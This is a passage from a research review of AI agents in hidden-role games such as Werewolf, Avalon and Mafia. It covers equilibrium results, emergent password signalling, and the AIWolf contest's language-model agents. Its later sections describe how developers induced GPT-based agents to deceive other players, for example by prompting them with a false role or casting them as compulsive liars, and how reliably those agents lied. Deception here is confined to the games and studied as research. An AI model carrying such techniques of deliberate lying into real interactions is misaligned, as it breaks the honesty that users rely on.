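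An Impostor that attacks only isolated Crewmates may be trying to avoid suspicion, or it may be trying to avoid the vote that interrupts the game after a witnessed attack. Keeping the interruption but making the vote's outcome random could distinguish these explanations. An Impostor that had been avoiding suspicion would then have no reason to wait until its target was alone.

In one game the researchers describe, the Impostor followed the pink Crewmate, tried to freeze it and missed. The other players could not tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed pink. The Impostor then followed the green Crewmate and missed again. Green immediately voted for the Impostor and almost never changed its vote. The Impostor voted for green at first, then switched to blue, who was wasting its vote on pink, already in jail. Eventually the purple Crewmate voted with green, and the Impostor lost.

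The first vote produced the false belief an Impostor would want, but it came from a missed shot. Unless training had favoured missing, this was an accident, not deception. The switch to blue looks more like a deliberate attempt to find an accusation that others would support, but it could equally be a habit of voting for whoever behaves oddly. Kopparapu and colleagues present their account as an interpretation after the fact, and win rates and a single recording provide little evidence to confirm or reject it.

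### Signals that start without a meaning

Votes in *Hidden Agenda* carried some information because they had consequences. In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) gave Werewolf agents a separate channel for symbols that had no consequences and, at the start of training, no meaning. They varied the length of messages and the number of different symbols. The villagers learned by reinforcement, while the werewolves followed a script.

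The researchers tested games of 9, 16 and 21 players. Villagers won considerably more often with the channel, but longer messages and larger vocabularies did not steadily improve the results.

Brandizzi and colleagues caution that better performance alone does not prove that the agents were communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, do accept that if adding a communication channel raises rewards, some information must be passing through it and affecting behaviour, but they regard this as a loose measure. They say a closer study should check separately for positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it has seen or is about to do, and positive listening, where a message changes what another agent does.

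An agent can send informative messages without any other agent listening to them. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found messages that predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other player. They propose detecting listening by changing a message while keeping everything else the same, then measuring how much the listener's choice of action changes.

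Even a message that passes both checks may contain no information about roles. Villagers could use a symbol just to agree on whom to vote for, which helps because scattered votes are easily wasted.

In a follow-up, *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2022) let agents in the same environment exchange messages over several rounds. The agents settled on a single word and used it as a password that exposed the werewolves. *Turing Test via Emergent Communication in the Game of Werewolf*, an earlier abstract of this work, compares the procedure to a Turing test.

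The comparison fits when the villagers learn and the wolves follow a script, because a password then identifies the players that have had the same training. Suppose a quarter of the other players are wolves, villagers send the password 95 per cent of the time, and wolves send it by chance 10 per cent of the time. A player who fails to send it is a wolf with probability 0.86, and one who sends it is a wolf with probability 0.03. If the wolves could learn to send the password as often as villagers do, it would no longer help the villagers identify them, and both probabilities would return to 0.25.

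Carminati and colleagues make the related theoretical point that if the majority could agree on a passphrase after the minority had fixed its strategy, it would learn everyone's role in the first round, making the game trivial. Villagers who train against wolves that cannot adapt have much the same advantage.

These signals have no meaning when training begins, so whether they can be honest or deceptive depends on how the agents come to use them. Once villagers treat a particular signal as the sign of a villager, a wolf that learned to send it would mislead them as much as one that said "I am a villager". A wolf following a script may send the signal by accident, but it has not learned to exploit its meaning. The rise in the villagers' win rate is therefore evidence about coordination, and possibly about recognising teammates, rather than about lying or catching liars.

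### What gives Merlin away

Chuchro used records of human games from ProAvalon, almost 6,000 of them with five players, instead of training agents on reward. The programs had to do the Assassin's job of naming Merlin after three missions had succeeded. Their input excluded the chat but included the spies' identities, which the Assassin also knows.

Chuchro's first attempt described each game with 500 numbers, which recorded, for each proposal, who made it, who was on the team, how each player voted and who belonged to the Resistance. This was too much detail for the amount of data, so programs fitted their training games but did little better than chance on new ones.

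The second attempt used knowledge of Avalon. Chuchro thought of nine features, tried every combination and kept the best four:

- how many correct votes the player cast, meaning approvals of teams without spies and rejections of teams with them
- how many correct teams the player proposed
- whether the player was the first to propose the entirely correct team
- whether the player's first proposal was correct

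Spies received zeros for all four, so that the program would not name one as Merlin.

| Method | Description of the game | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 500 numbers | 60.3% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 500 numbers | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| Linear classifier | Four features per player | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| Neural network | Four features per player | 49.6% | 40.5% |
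| Non-linear classifier | Four features per player | 55.7% | 41.9% |

The best program's lead of 1.1 percentage points over human Assassins, who were right in 44.8 per cent of games, is too small to mean much. Chuchro tested on ten sets of games, one of which had 455, so there were probably about 4,550 in all, and a one-point difference could easily arise by chance in a sample that size. The program's reported score may also be slightly too high if Chuchro used the same games to choose the best of several hundred combinations of features and to report the result.

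The lead over the 33.3 per cent expected by chance is much more secure. It measures how much Merlins' votes and proposals reveal about what they know, and so how far their concealment fails. It does not show how Merlins tried to hide, because the four features do not distinguish a Merlin who votes down a good team on purpose from an ordinary member who does so by mistake. One could look for bluffs by counting how often Merlins reject teams they know to be good and comparing this with the rate for ordinary members in the same positions, in both games the Resistance won and games it lost.

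When the program guessed wrong about who Merlin was, it chose Percival 52.2 per cent of the time and the ordinary Resistance member 47.8 per cent. Percival is a Resistance member who sees two players, Merlin and a spy called Morgana, without knowing which is which. Chuchro had expected the program to mistake Percival for Merlin much more often, since Percival also knows more than an ordinary member.

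Human Assassins kept nearly the same success rate, 43 to 44 per cent, in games with more Resistance members, even though a random guess is less likely to be right there (with four possible Merlins, for example, it would be right only a quarter of the time). The extra players seem to have done surprisingly little to hide Merlin. Chuchro expected a program to find the larger games harder but had not yet tested it on them.

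## Mathematical solutions of Mafia and Avalon, 2006 to 2023

Researchers judged most of these programs by their win rates against other programs or against people of unknown skill. A more reliable standard is the equilibrium value, the win rate a team can guarantee however well the other side plays. Mathematicians have calculated it for simple forms of Mafia and, assuming players can exchange private messages, for small games of Avalon.

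### Voting by lot

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008), which first circulated in 2006, begins with a game of only mafiosi and ordinary citizens. When the others vote a player out, that player's side becomes public.

The citizens' best strategy is to choose the victim at random. With ten players left, everyone announces a number from 0 to 9 at the same moment. They add up the numbers and all vote for the player assigned to the last digit of the total. One randomly chosen number is enough to make that digit random, so the mafiosi can't control it. They also can't block the vote while the citizens are in the majority.

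However long the citizens talk, their vote is no more likely to hit a mafioso than a random draw. Whatever plan they follow, each mafioso can act exactly as a citizen in the same seat would, which leaves no evidence to tell the two apart. This holds only if the imitation is perfect, and Migdał (2010) points out in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* that the argument assumes nobody blushes when accused.

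The citizens must also use a single shared lottery to decide their votes. If they each vote at random separately, the mafiosi can agree on a target and their votes will look like everyone else's. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), an analysis of the television game *The Traitors*, proposes the simpler remedy of having everyone vote for the person to their left, so that any other vote stands out.

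### How many mafiosi make the game fair

When the citizens choose whom to eliminate at random, the two sides have comparable chances of winning if the number of mafiosi is around the square root of the number of players. A larger group therefore needs a smaller share of mafiosi for a balanced game.

In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the mafia won half the time when it had about 0.643√*R* members in a game of *R* players, or roughly 6 in 100 and 64 in 10,000. This number grows with the square root of *R* because a day and a night together remove two players, but only the vote can remove a mafioso. By Migdał's approximation, each mafioso is still in the game with probability √(*r*/*R*) when *r* players remain. In a game of 100 players, a mafioso has about a one in five chance of being among the last four, so if there were five mafiosi, one of them would remain on average and the finish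 would be close. With 10,000 players the chance is one in fifty, so it takes about fifty mafiosi for one to remain.

For small games, the mafia's exact chance of winning with *m* mafiosi among *n* players is

*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1)

The first term covers votes that remove a citizen, and the second covers votes that remove a mafioso. The mafia's chance of winning is 0 once no mafiosi are left and 1 once they outnumber the citizens. With three mafiosi among fifteen players, the formula gives the mafia about a 75 per cent chance, so a village of the size AIWolf uses would do badly without its special roles.

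Adding citizens to a game of Mafia doesn't always improve their chances of winning. A single mafioso wins 37.5 per cent of games with four players, but 40.6 per cent with nine. With an even number of players, the last vote can be between one citizen and the mafioso, who each have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, while with an odd number it is among three players, and the mafioso survives two times in three.

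The proof that voting out a randomly chosen player is best for both sides omits the case where the sides are equal in number, which Wang (2024) considers in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*. If the chosen player is a werewolf, the werewolves should all vote for the same villager instead. This ties the vote and gives them an even chance of removing the villager rather than the werewolf. With two werewolves and two villagers left, this strategy raises the werewolves' chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8.

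### A detective who vouches for citizens

Adding a single detective, who checks one player each night as the seer does in Werewolf, shifts the balance sharply toward the citizens. Braverman and colleagues proved that the mafia then needs to be a fixed fraction of all the players to have a comparable chance of winning. Their proof covers mafias of up to one player in 49 and does not give exact odds.

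The detective helps more by identifying citizens, who can then cooperate safely, than by exposing mafiosi. A detective can expect to live long enough to check only about half of the mafia, and if the mafia is much larger than the square root of the number of players, the other half is still enough to win.

In the proof's strategy, the detective checks players at random for a while and says nothing, while everyone votes at random. The detective then sends an encrypted list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it and asks the town to vote the detective out. This removal reveals the detective's role, which proves the list is genuine. From then on, the listed citizens secretly agree each day on a target outside the list, much as the mafia does each night, and the other citizens vote with them.

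A mafioso gains nothing by also claiming to be the detective, because the town removes everyone who makes that claim. Wang objects that many real games neither reveal the roles of removed players nor allow private messages. In AIWolf, for example, removed players' roles stay hidden, so removing two players who both claim to be the seer would not show the village which of them had lied.

Encryption matters to the result. Braverman and colleagues also describe a strategy without it, in which the detective waits until more than half of the surviving players are confirmed citizens and then publishes their names. Against this strategy, even a mafia of about √*R* members has a real chance of winning, because it may kill the detective first.

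### Avalon by hand

Christiano (2018), in *Solving avalon with whispering*, analysed Avalon assuming that any two players can talk without the others noticing. Carminati and colleagues report the values Christiano derived by hand. With five players, the Resistance can guarantee a 3/10 chance of winning without Merlin and a 2/3 chance with Merlin. With six players, the chances are 1/3 and 3/4.

The Resistance's chance of winning is 3/10 because it has three tries at finding the only one of the ten possible trios without a spy. The spies lose nothing by letting both two-player missions succeed, so the Resistance needs to win one of the three missions that take three players. If the spies play exactly one sabotage card on every three-player mission they join, and otherwise act as Resistance members would, a failed mission rules out that trio and reveals nothing about the other nine.

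Merlin knows who the three Resistance members are but must not be recognised. *Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben's Blog, 2017) describes a solution to the five-player game that needs only slips of paper. Each player secretly fills in a slip. Merlin writes the names of the three Resistance members, the other two Resistance members write gibberish, and the two spies write whatever they like. The players shuffle the slips and choose mission teams from one readable list until a mission fails, then switch to another. The spies can forge at most two lists, and each forged list can cause only one failure, so at least three of the five missions succeed.

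The spies learn nothing about who Merlin is from the shuffled slips, because they already knew who was innocent. The Assassin can only guess among three players and is right a third of the time. Because the Assassin can always guess at random, no strategy lets the Resistance win more than 2/3 of the time, and the value is exactly 2/3.

Christiano shortened the analysis by assuming that the two smallest missions always succeed. Carminati and colleagues found that this assumption is valid for the versions Christiano solved but not for every version of Avalon, because the spies may learn something about Merlin from each proposed team, and skipping missions changes how much they learn. *Simplifying avalon* (Christiano, 2018) gave a shortcut for six players that Carminati and colleagues later proved correct.

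### Two selves in every seat

Carminati and colleagues had to define best play for hidden-role games in general before they could solve harder versions. A Nash equilibrium is too weak a definition because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, if all the Resistance members ignore messages, none of them gains by starting to send useful ones, so a team that never cooperates can still be in equilibrium.

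They look instead for the majority's best strategy as a team. This requires fixed teams, so they split each player into a good self and a bad self. In seat 3, the good self plays if the player draws a Resistance card, and the bad self plays if the player draws a spy card. Five-player Resistance becomes a game between five good selves and five bad ones. Roles remain hidden because both selves use the same name, so the other players see what seat 3 does but not which self is playing.

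The good selves choose the strategy that does best against the bad selves' best reply. In another version of the definition, one adversary controls all the bad selves and so coordinates them perfectly. The two definitions give the same result in the versions of Avalon that Carminati and colleagues solved, because the spies already know everything they would need to tell one another.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the same whichever side commits to its strategy first. This usually isn't true in a hidden-role game with private messages, because a majority that chose second could expose the minority with a password the minority didn't know. The majority therefore has to commit first, and the minority knows its entire plan, including any password. The value is then what the majority can win in the worst case, when the minority knows exactly how the majority will respond to every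 message.

### Doing without a trusted mediator

Players can hold endlessly many different conversations, and no program could search them all. Carminati and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a mediator who is certain to be on the majority's side. They prove that the majority then loses nothing by following a fixed routine:

1. Every majority player privately tells the mediator everything they have observed.
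2. The mediator privately recommends an action to every player, including those in the minority.
3. The majority players do what the mediator recommends.

Spies can lie to the mediator and ignore its advice, but they reveal themselves if they send a report that a Resistance member could not have sent. Only the mediator and the adversary who controls the Spies make decisions, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game. CFR therefore has the convergence guarantee that it lacks when DeepRole uses it in Avalon.

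Real players have no such mediator. But if the minority makes up less than half of the players, the group can replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from secret inputs without revealing them.

One basic technique splits a secret into pieces. Suppose a player in a five-player game wants to store the number 4 so that two spies cannot read it. She draws a random curve of the form 4 + *ax* + *bx*² and privately tells each player its height at a different point. Any three players can work out the curve and recover the 4, but two cannot, because every possible secret has a curve that passes through both of their points. The players can also do arithmetic on the pieces, so they can carry out the mediator's calculations together without anyone seeing the inputs. Further checks deal with players who hand in false pieces.

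### Five players matching pennies

Carminati and colleagues use a simpler game to show how much private messages can help. Five players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One of them, picked at random, is secretly the adversary, and the other four win only if all five choices match.

Without communication, the four do best by choosing at random. They succeed only if all four pick the same number as the adversary, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Public discussion doesn't help, because the adversary takes part as if innocent, hears any agreement and chooses the other number.

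With private messages, the players can imitate a mediator who recommends a number to each of them. The mediator picks at random from twelve sets of recommendations. Two of the sets give everyone the same number, and the other ten give one player a different number from the rest.

Suppose the adversary receives a 0. Six equally likely sets are consistent with this:

| Recommendations to the other four | Number of sets | Result |
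|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | The four win if the adversary plays 0 |
| All 1 | 1 | The four win if the adversary plays 1 |
| Three 0s and one 1 | 4 | The adversary wins |

The four win in exactly one of the six cases, whatever the adversary plays. They cannot do better, because an adversary who follows the recommendation one time in six, and otherwise does the opposite, limits every strategy to a 1/6 win rate. The mediator achieves this rate by deliberately misleading one player, who may be the adversary. In most games that player is honest and the team loses, but 1/6 is still more than twice 1/16.

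### Exact values for five players

Carminati and colleagues applied the method to five versions of Avalon with five players. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin cannot see.

| Special roles | Resistance's equilibrium value | Three missions succeed | Spies then name Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Resistance) | 3/10 = 30.0% | 30.0% | n/a |
| Merlin | 2/3 ≈ 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 731/1782 ≈ 41.0% | 66.9% | 38.7% |
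| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 ≈ 27.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 ≈ 55.8% | 90.5% | 38.3% |

The Resistance could win every time if everyone's team were public. The first two values match Christiano's. Hiding a single spy from Merlin lowers the Resistance's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, partly because the Resistance completes fewer missions and partly because the missions it tries reveal more about Merlin. A fraction such as 731/1782 probably comes from a complicated mixture of strategies, and Carminati and colleagues expect people to find most of these solutions inscrutable.

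With two Mordreds, Merlin sees no spies. The value of the game to the Resistance is still higher than the 20 per cent one might expect if it found the right trio 30 per cent of the time and lost a third of those games to a lucky guess by the Assassin. It is higher because Merlin, despite knowing nothing, has a role that no other player has.

Carminati and colleagues explain the effect with a game in which three players, two on the majority side and one on the minority side, elect a winner. If the two majority cards are identical, the minority player can claim to hold one, and the majority wins at most two-thirds of the time. But if one card is marked with a circle and the other with a square, everyone can announce their mark. The minority player must then claim one of those marks or admit to having neither. When two players announce the same mark, the player with the other mark must be on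 the majority side, so the majority always wins.

In Avalon, Merlin can privately identify themselves to the simulated mediator, which then sends Merlin on every mission. That leaves six possible trios instead of ten, and three tries find the right one half the time. However, this makes Merlin easier to recognise. If the first trio is right, the Assassin has three equally likely candidates, but after an earlier failure only two players have been on every mission, so the Assassin chooses between them. The Resistance wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18.

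### How far DeepRole was from ideal play

In the version with only Merlin, which DeepRole plays, the Resistance can guarantee a 66.7 per cent chance of winning. When five copies of DeepRole played one another, the Resistance won 34.4 per cent of games. The gap does not measure how badly DeepRole plays, because the two cases differ in several ways.

The main difference is probably communication. The ideal Resistance can use Merlin's knowledge without revealing Merlin, but DeepRole's Merlin can share knowledge only through proposals and votes, which the Assassin also sees. Nobody has calculated the equilibrium value of full Avalon for silent players, so it is unknown how much of the gap a perfect silent program could close. Nor has anyone calculated the value when players can send only public messages. Carminati and colleagues proved that computing such values is hard for hidden-role games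 in general, and left open whether it can always be done in finite time.

DeepRole also plays both teams imperfectly. Its mistakes as the Resistance lower that team's 34.4 per cent win rate, while its mistakes as the spies raise it. Against the best possible spies, its Resistance might win even less often.

The rules also differ slightly. In Serrino and colleagues' version only, the Resistance loses the game after five rejected proposals in a row. This should not change the ideal figure, because the three Resistance members can approve any team they agree on, and at most two of five successive proposers are spies. The rule could still lower DeepRole's figure, since its Resistance members sometimes reject the fifth proposal.

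Some of the shortfall must come from failed missions. DeepRole's Resistance won 34.4 per cent of games. If its Assassins guessed at random, the Resistance completed three missions in only about 52 per cent of games, and if they guessed better than that, it completed them more often. The ideal Resistance always completes them. A Resistance whose Merlin sees no spies can guarantee a win rate of only 27.8 per cent, even with private messages. DeepRole did better without messages, which hints that some of Merlin's knowledge reached its teammates, though weak play by the spies could also explain the difference.

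On ProAvalon, where people could chat in public, the Resistance won 40.3 per cent of all-human games, which was also far from the ideal.

### Best play without persuasion

The best ways to communicate in these solutions are to announce random numbers, send encrypted lists and exchange pieces of secrets that are meaningless on their own. Players have no reason to accuse one another or defend themselves. Carminati and colleagues contrast this with language-model players, which talk in plain human language.

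People could not run most of these protocols at a table, although the slips of paper would work. Programs could run them without a private channel, because public-key encryption lets two players exchange secret messages in public, provided that the others lack the computing power to break the code. In principle, five programs with an ordinary public chat could therefore reach the 2/3.

Against opponents who play this way, a liar cannot gain by sounding sincere or telling a better story, because neither affects the protocol. A spy can still submit false information, but the majority chose a strategy that accounts for every plausible lie. If the spies forge two lists of innocent players, the Resistance loses two missions but never a third. In the game with two Mordreds, one optimal strategy for the spies is never to claim to be Merlin and to report what an ordinary Resistance member would.

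Concealment works much better. In plain Resistance, spies who act like innocent players except when they secretly play sabotage cards win 70 per cent of games against ideal opponents. In the simplest form of Mafia, the mafia can do no better than imitate citizens until the two sides are equal in number.

False claims may be more useful in games like AIWolf, where players cannot send private messages and never learn the roles of eliminated players. In the three-player Werewolf game that Osawa and Satoh solved, the werewolf's best strategy was to pose as the seer. Nobody has solved the full AIWolf game, so it is unclear how much of a false seer's success there comes from the strength of the lie and how much from the listeners' mistakes.

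## AIWolf's natural-language contest before and after language models

The ideal strategies for Mafia and Avalon leave no room for persuasion. AIWolf's organisers wanted programs that could persuade, and alongside the protocol contest they ran a division in which agents talked in ordinary Japanese or English. Early entrants relied on templates and keywords, but by 2023 most used large language models. The five-player game and several teams stayed the same, so the contest allows a rough comparison of agents before and after large language models.

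### Why hold a contest in ordinary language

Kano, Aranha and colleagues argue in *Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (2019) that research on dialogue systems lacked a good test and that Werewolf supplies one, because a player who answers vaguely or inconsistently will lose. Players also chat between accusations, so the game is a step towards general conversation that doesn't require a program to talk about every topic.

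The rules for roles and votes closely follow those of the protocol division. According to the organisers' AIWolfDial site, the main differences are the language and how agents connect. Entrants run their agents on their own machines and play over the internet, so they can use large models or commercial services. In the preliminary round, five copies of one agent play each other, and in the main round different teams' agents meet. Messages may not contain emojis or other unpronounceable symbols, because the organisers hope that robots will one day play the game aloud.

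Judges read the game records and score each agent on five questions:

- Is its wording natural?
- Do its messages fit the conversation?
- Does it avoid contradicting itself?
- Do its votes, attacks and checks match what it said?
- Is its wording varied, and does it keep up a consistent character?

Win rates did not count at first. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) explain in *AIWolfDial 2023* that they could not run enough games, that earlier agents had not understood one another well enough for winning to mean much, and that an agent could win without any meaningful conversation. They also considered an interesting game more important than a win. The developers of ChatWolf, a 2023 agent, put fluent talk ahead of winning because win rates were not among the criteria.

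### Templates, keywords and a translator, 2019

Five teams entered in 2019. One entry, CanisLupus, talked like a detective in a mystery novel. It split each message into words and looked for certain combinations. If it found "divined", an agent's name and "werewolf", it treated the sentence as the protocol message DIVINED Agent3 WEREWOLF. A rule this simple could presumably misread "I divined agent 3, who is not a werewolf". To reply, the program picked a prepared sentence and filled in a name. It also scored each player using 18 kinds of reason to favor or disfavor them, and voted for the player with the lowest total. For example, a player lost four points for voting against someone the program favored.

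Dreaming sorted messages by keyword and answered each category with stock lines. It answered accusations with lines such as "That is not true. I am a human!", whatever the accuser's reasons. If it couldn't understand a question, it said so, and when it had nothing better to say, it said it would keep dreaming. Forestsan tried to avoid attention by asking other players questions and answering theirs with lines like "I won't tell you".

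These agents lied according to rules. As the werewolf or the possessed player, Dreaming could pose as the seer if at most one player had already claimed that role. As the possessed player, Forestsan always revealed itself on the second day.

Udon translated everything it read into the AIWolf protocol before deciding what to do. It could give reasons for its suspicions, and it had five personality settings, one of which made it more willing to believe other players. The judges gave it the highest average score for the Japanese games, 4.0 out of 5.

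Only Dreaming had an English version, so for the English games the organisers ran the other agents' messages through Google Translate. Average scores fell to 3.06 for Udon and from 3.4 to 2.0 for another agent, Kanolab, but CanisLupus rose from 3.52 to 3.93 and came first. Translation would tend to hurt agents that look for exact words, but that can't explain why CanisLupus improved. The fractions in the scores suggest there were only five judges for Japanese and three for English, so one judge's taste could change an average substantially.

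### GPT-4 against a rule-based agent, 2023

For the 2023 contest, the organisers raised the time limit for a reply from five seconds to five minutes because they expected entrants to use services such as ChatGPT. Four of the six agents in the Japanese games used OpenAI's GPT models. A fifth, ChatWolf, used a smaller Japanese language model that its developers had trained further on 48 games of Werewolf.

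The sixth agent, am, had no language model. Its developers had taken the runner-up from the 2018 contest and added more things to say, including "ummm" for when it had nothing to contribute. It is the best basis for comparing the two periods because the same judges scored it and the GPT-based agents. The table gives average scores for the Japanese games.

| Criterion | Five agents, 2019 | am, 2023 | Four GPT-based agents, 2023 |
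|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wording | 3.24 | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| Fit with the conversation | 3.16 | 3.35 | 3.79 |
| No contradictions | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| Actions match words | 3.52 | 3.80 | 3.38 |
| Variety and character | 3.08 | 2.10 | 3.69 |
| Average | 3.26 | 3.22 | 3.67 |

The GPT-based agents sounded more natural and far less repetitive than am, but they contradicted themselves almost as much, and their actions matched their words less well. None of the six agents beat am on this last criterion. Kano and colleagues suggest that am's hand-tuned rules worked better than prompts because a model that chooses its vote from the conversation can be misled by other players' muddled messages or lose important ones when the record grows too long.

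However, the scores for matching actions to words are hard to trust. The second-highest, 3.55, went to sUper IL, which chose its votes, checks and attacks at random. It also had the best overall average. Some of its random votes may have happened to fit what it had said, or its fluent messages may have made the judges more generous.

The organisers reported a large improvement over the previous year, but the scores cannot measure progress across the whole period. The best Japanese agent averaged 4.00 in 2019 and 4.01 in 2023, although GPT-4 writes far better than a program that fills in templates. The judges probably expected more by 2023.

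### A werewolf that confessed and won

Kano and colleagues published one of the 2023 games with a commentary. Agent 1, the seer, truthfully reported that agent 2 was human. Agent 2, the possessed player, then made a sound move by also claiming to be the seer and reporting that agent 4 was human. But in its next message, agent 2 named the two players claiming to be the seer and referred to itself as though it were someone else. Soon afterwards, it accused agent 4 of falsely claiming to be the seer and urged everybody to vote for agent 4. Agent 4 had made no such claim, and agent 2 had just vouched for it.

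Agent 2 used GPT-4 and a smaller language model that estimated roles. The agent easily made a false claim but lost track of it within two turns.

The players voted out the real seer. That night the werewolf, the rule-based agent am, killed its own ally, the possessed player agent 2. The next day am announced, "Wow, I'm a werewolf", which the commentary interprets as an attempt to join forces with the possessed player. But the only players left besides am were two villagers.

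One of them, a GPT-4 agent called kanolab, had said in the same turn, before it could see the confession, that it trusted the werewolf. After seeing the confession, it called for a vote against the werewolf, and when the werewolf said it wanted to eat delicious humans, kanolab asked it to stop. The other villager, ChatWolf, wrote messages that made little sense. It thanked everyone, said it would be the fortune teller tomorrow, and voted with the werewolf against kanolab, and the werewolf won.

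An agent can therefore win even after giving itself away, if the other players don't act on what they hear. This is only one game, but it illustrates why the organisers hesitated to rank agents by wins.

### Rankings and win rates, 2024 and 2025

Later contests did count wins, and also changed the judging, the language and the size of the game.

| Contest | Language | Players | How judges scored agents | Games used for win rates |
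|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Japanese, and English partly by machine translation | 5 | Marks from 1 to 5 | None |
| 2023 | Japanese and English | 5 | Marks from 1 to 5 | None |
| Winter 2024 | Japanese | 5 | Rankings by four students | 210 |
| 2025, small game | English | 5 | Rankings by four people and two language models | 120 |
| 2025, large game | English | 13 | Rankings by four people and two language models | 13 |

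Japan's winter 2024 domestic contest introduced the rankings because the five-point marks had been unstable, according to *人狼知能コンテスト 2024冬季国内大会自然言語部門の概要* (狩野, 渡邉 and colleagues, 2025). The organisers also hid the teams' names from the students where necessary. Rankings are fairer within a contest, but they can't show whether the whole field has improved, since some team always comes last. Win rates have the same limitation, because when one team plays better, others lose more often.

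UEC-IL and kanolab had the highest win rates that winter, about 56 per cent each, and also ranked highest for consistency and for fitting the conversation. The lowest win rate was 44 per cent. Each team played about 150 games, so the standard error is four percentage points and most of the differences between teams could be luck.

In the 2025 five-player games, CanisLupus, now running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won most often, at 67 per cent. The human judges preferred sunamelli, which won 60 per cent, and put yharada second, although it won only 46 per cent. Members of Kano's laboratory, which had entered yharada and one other agent, helped with the judging. But the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5 also judged the games and ranked yharada highly, so favouritism need not explain its second place.

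Katsuki Ohto's agent Mille, which translated a 2017 protocol player into English, competed in the 2025 contest. It recognised other players' sentences by comparing them with stored examples, and misread many of them as role claims or reports of a check. The human judges ranked it last on all five criteria, yet it won 44 per cent of its 77 games. The average agent won 52 per cent, but the difference is little more than one standard error. An agent from the team Character-Lab, which used the much newer GPT-5 mini, won 35 per cent.

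Ohto had used a language model the winter before, when Mille won 51 per cent of its games and the judges ranked it in the middle of the field. Giving up the model seems to have hurt Mille's standing with the judges much more than its win rate, although its opponents and the language had also changed.

The thirteen-player games were harder for all the agents. They had three werewolves, who could confer in secret, and a sixth judging question about teamwork. In their 2025 overview, Kano and colleagues describe agents that left direct questions unanswered, ignored role claims, repeated themselves or complained that it was quiet before anyone had had a turn to speak. The werewolves also cooperated poorly. Several agents agreed one after another with whatever somebody had just said.

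Six teams had to fill thirteen seats, so some entered identical copies of their agent. The human judges gave three copies of one agent average ranks of 5.20, 5.42 and 7.17 for teamwork. Gaps of up to two places between different agents may therefore only reflect noise in the judging.

The organisers changed the format again for 2026. According to ACL's call for entries, the contest would include games of five and nine players in English, and a new track in which agents can speak up to four times a day without waiting for a turn. No overview of the results seems to have appeared yet.

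### What the contest measured about lying

None of the judging questions covers whether an agent lied or was believed. The question about contradictions comes closest, since an agent that falsely claims to be the seer should lose marks if it forgets its story. But a convincing liar can earn the same score as a consistent honest player, and a confused villager can score as low as an exposed werewolf.

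Wins by role are somewhat more informative. If everyone in a five-player game voted at random, the wolves' side would win 8 games in 15, or 53 per cent. It won 46 per cent in the winter of 2024 and 41 per cent in 2025, a difference small enough to be chance. Its win rate across the 330 games was about three standard errors below the rate for random voting, so the seer's information and the discussion probably helped the village more than false claims helped the wolves.

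Individual teams played too few games as the werewolf to show which agents lied well. CanisLupus won 10 of 29 werewolf games in the first contest and 12 of 16 in the second, after moving to a stronger model. Kanolab's agents won 18 of 30 in the first contest and 6 of 15 in the second.

The organisers have repeatedly doubted that language models can lie on purpose. In 2023, Kano and colleagues wrote that a liar must keep track of a true and a false version of its situation at the same time, and of how both look to the other players. After the winter contest, 狩野 and colleagues listed the models' inability to lie deliberately within a single session as an unsolved problem. By late 2025, the organisers were calling it an open question whether models can lie deliberately.

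Models could produce false claims, as agent 2 did. It is less clear whether they could do so as part of a plan and keep the story consistent, and many entrants did not rely on them to try. Kanolab's developers worried in 2023 that GPT-4 would reveal its role, so they told it that it was a villager when it was the werewolf, and the seer when it was the possessed player, while still instructing it to help the wolves win. Mille's language model received only the false role. When such a model outputs "I am a villager", it is repeating its prompt, and the deception comes from the programmer, much as it did with the talking DeepRole spies that spoke as if they were innocent.

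Other teams gave their models the true role and told them to hide it. The werewolf version of sUper IL was told never to admit its role, but its first message each day followed a rule. On the first day, it could introduce itself as an ill-informed villager, or as a seer with either a "human" or a "werewolf" result. MIV's developers, who entered the agent in the 2023 English games, described their possessed player to the model as a compulsive liar. They found that language models either deceived too obviously or failed to deceive at all.

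The overviews report no direct comparison of these methods, though one would be straightforward. A team could run the same agent in the same seats, telling the model its true role in half the games and a false one in the other half, then count contradictions, confessions and wins.

In the winter contest, agents also sometimes revealed their roles when another agent kept asking, and an agent could persuade others of a claim by repeating it. The same overview prints part of a game in which the seer and a villager, on the second day, kept proposing to vote for a player who had already left. Only the werewolf noticed. It pointed out the mistake, which made it sound like the most sensible player without a false claim about its role, and then tried to turn the vote against the seer.

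Mikami and Yamato (2026) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Protocols and Natural Language for Tactical Communication in Werewolf AI* that that kind of influence is separate from being right. They used game records to check how often agents guessed roles correctly and how often their attempts to steer the vote succeeded. Some agents guessed roles well but swayed nobody, while others led the village's vote despite guessing wrongly.

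## Language-model players compared with the older agents, 2022 to 2026

Language models brought open conversation to hidden-role games, but the early ones played badly on their own. Researchers soon combined them with parts of the older agents, such as tree search, explicit beliefs, reinforcement learning and even CFR. These hybrids give some idea of which of the older agents' skills a language model can replace.

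### Cicero, 2022

A program for Diplomacy, a board game without hidden roles, linked the two periods. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, so players must work out one another's intentions.

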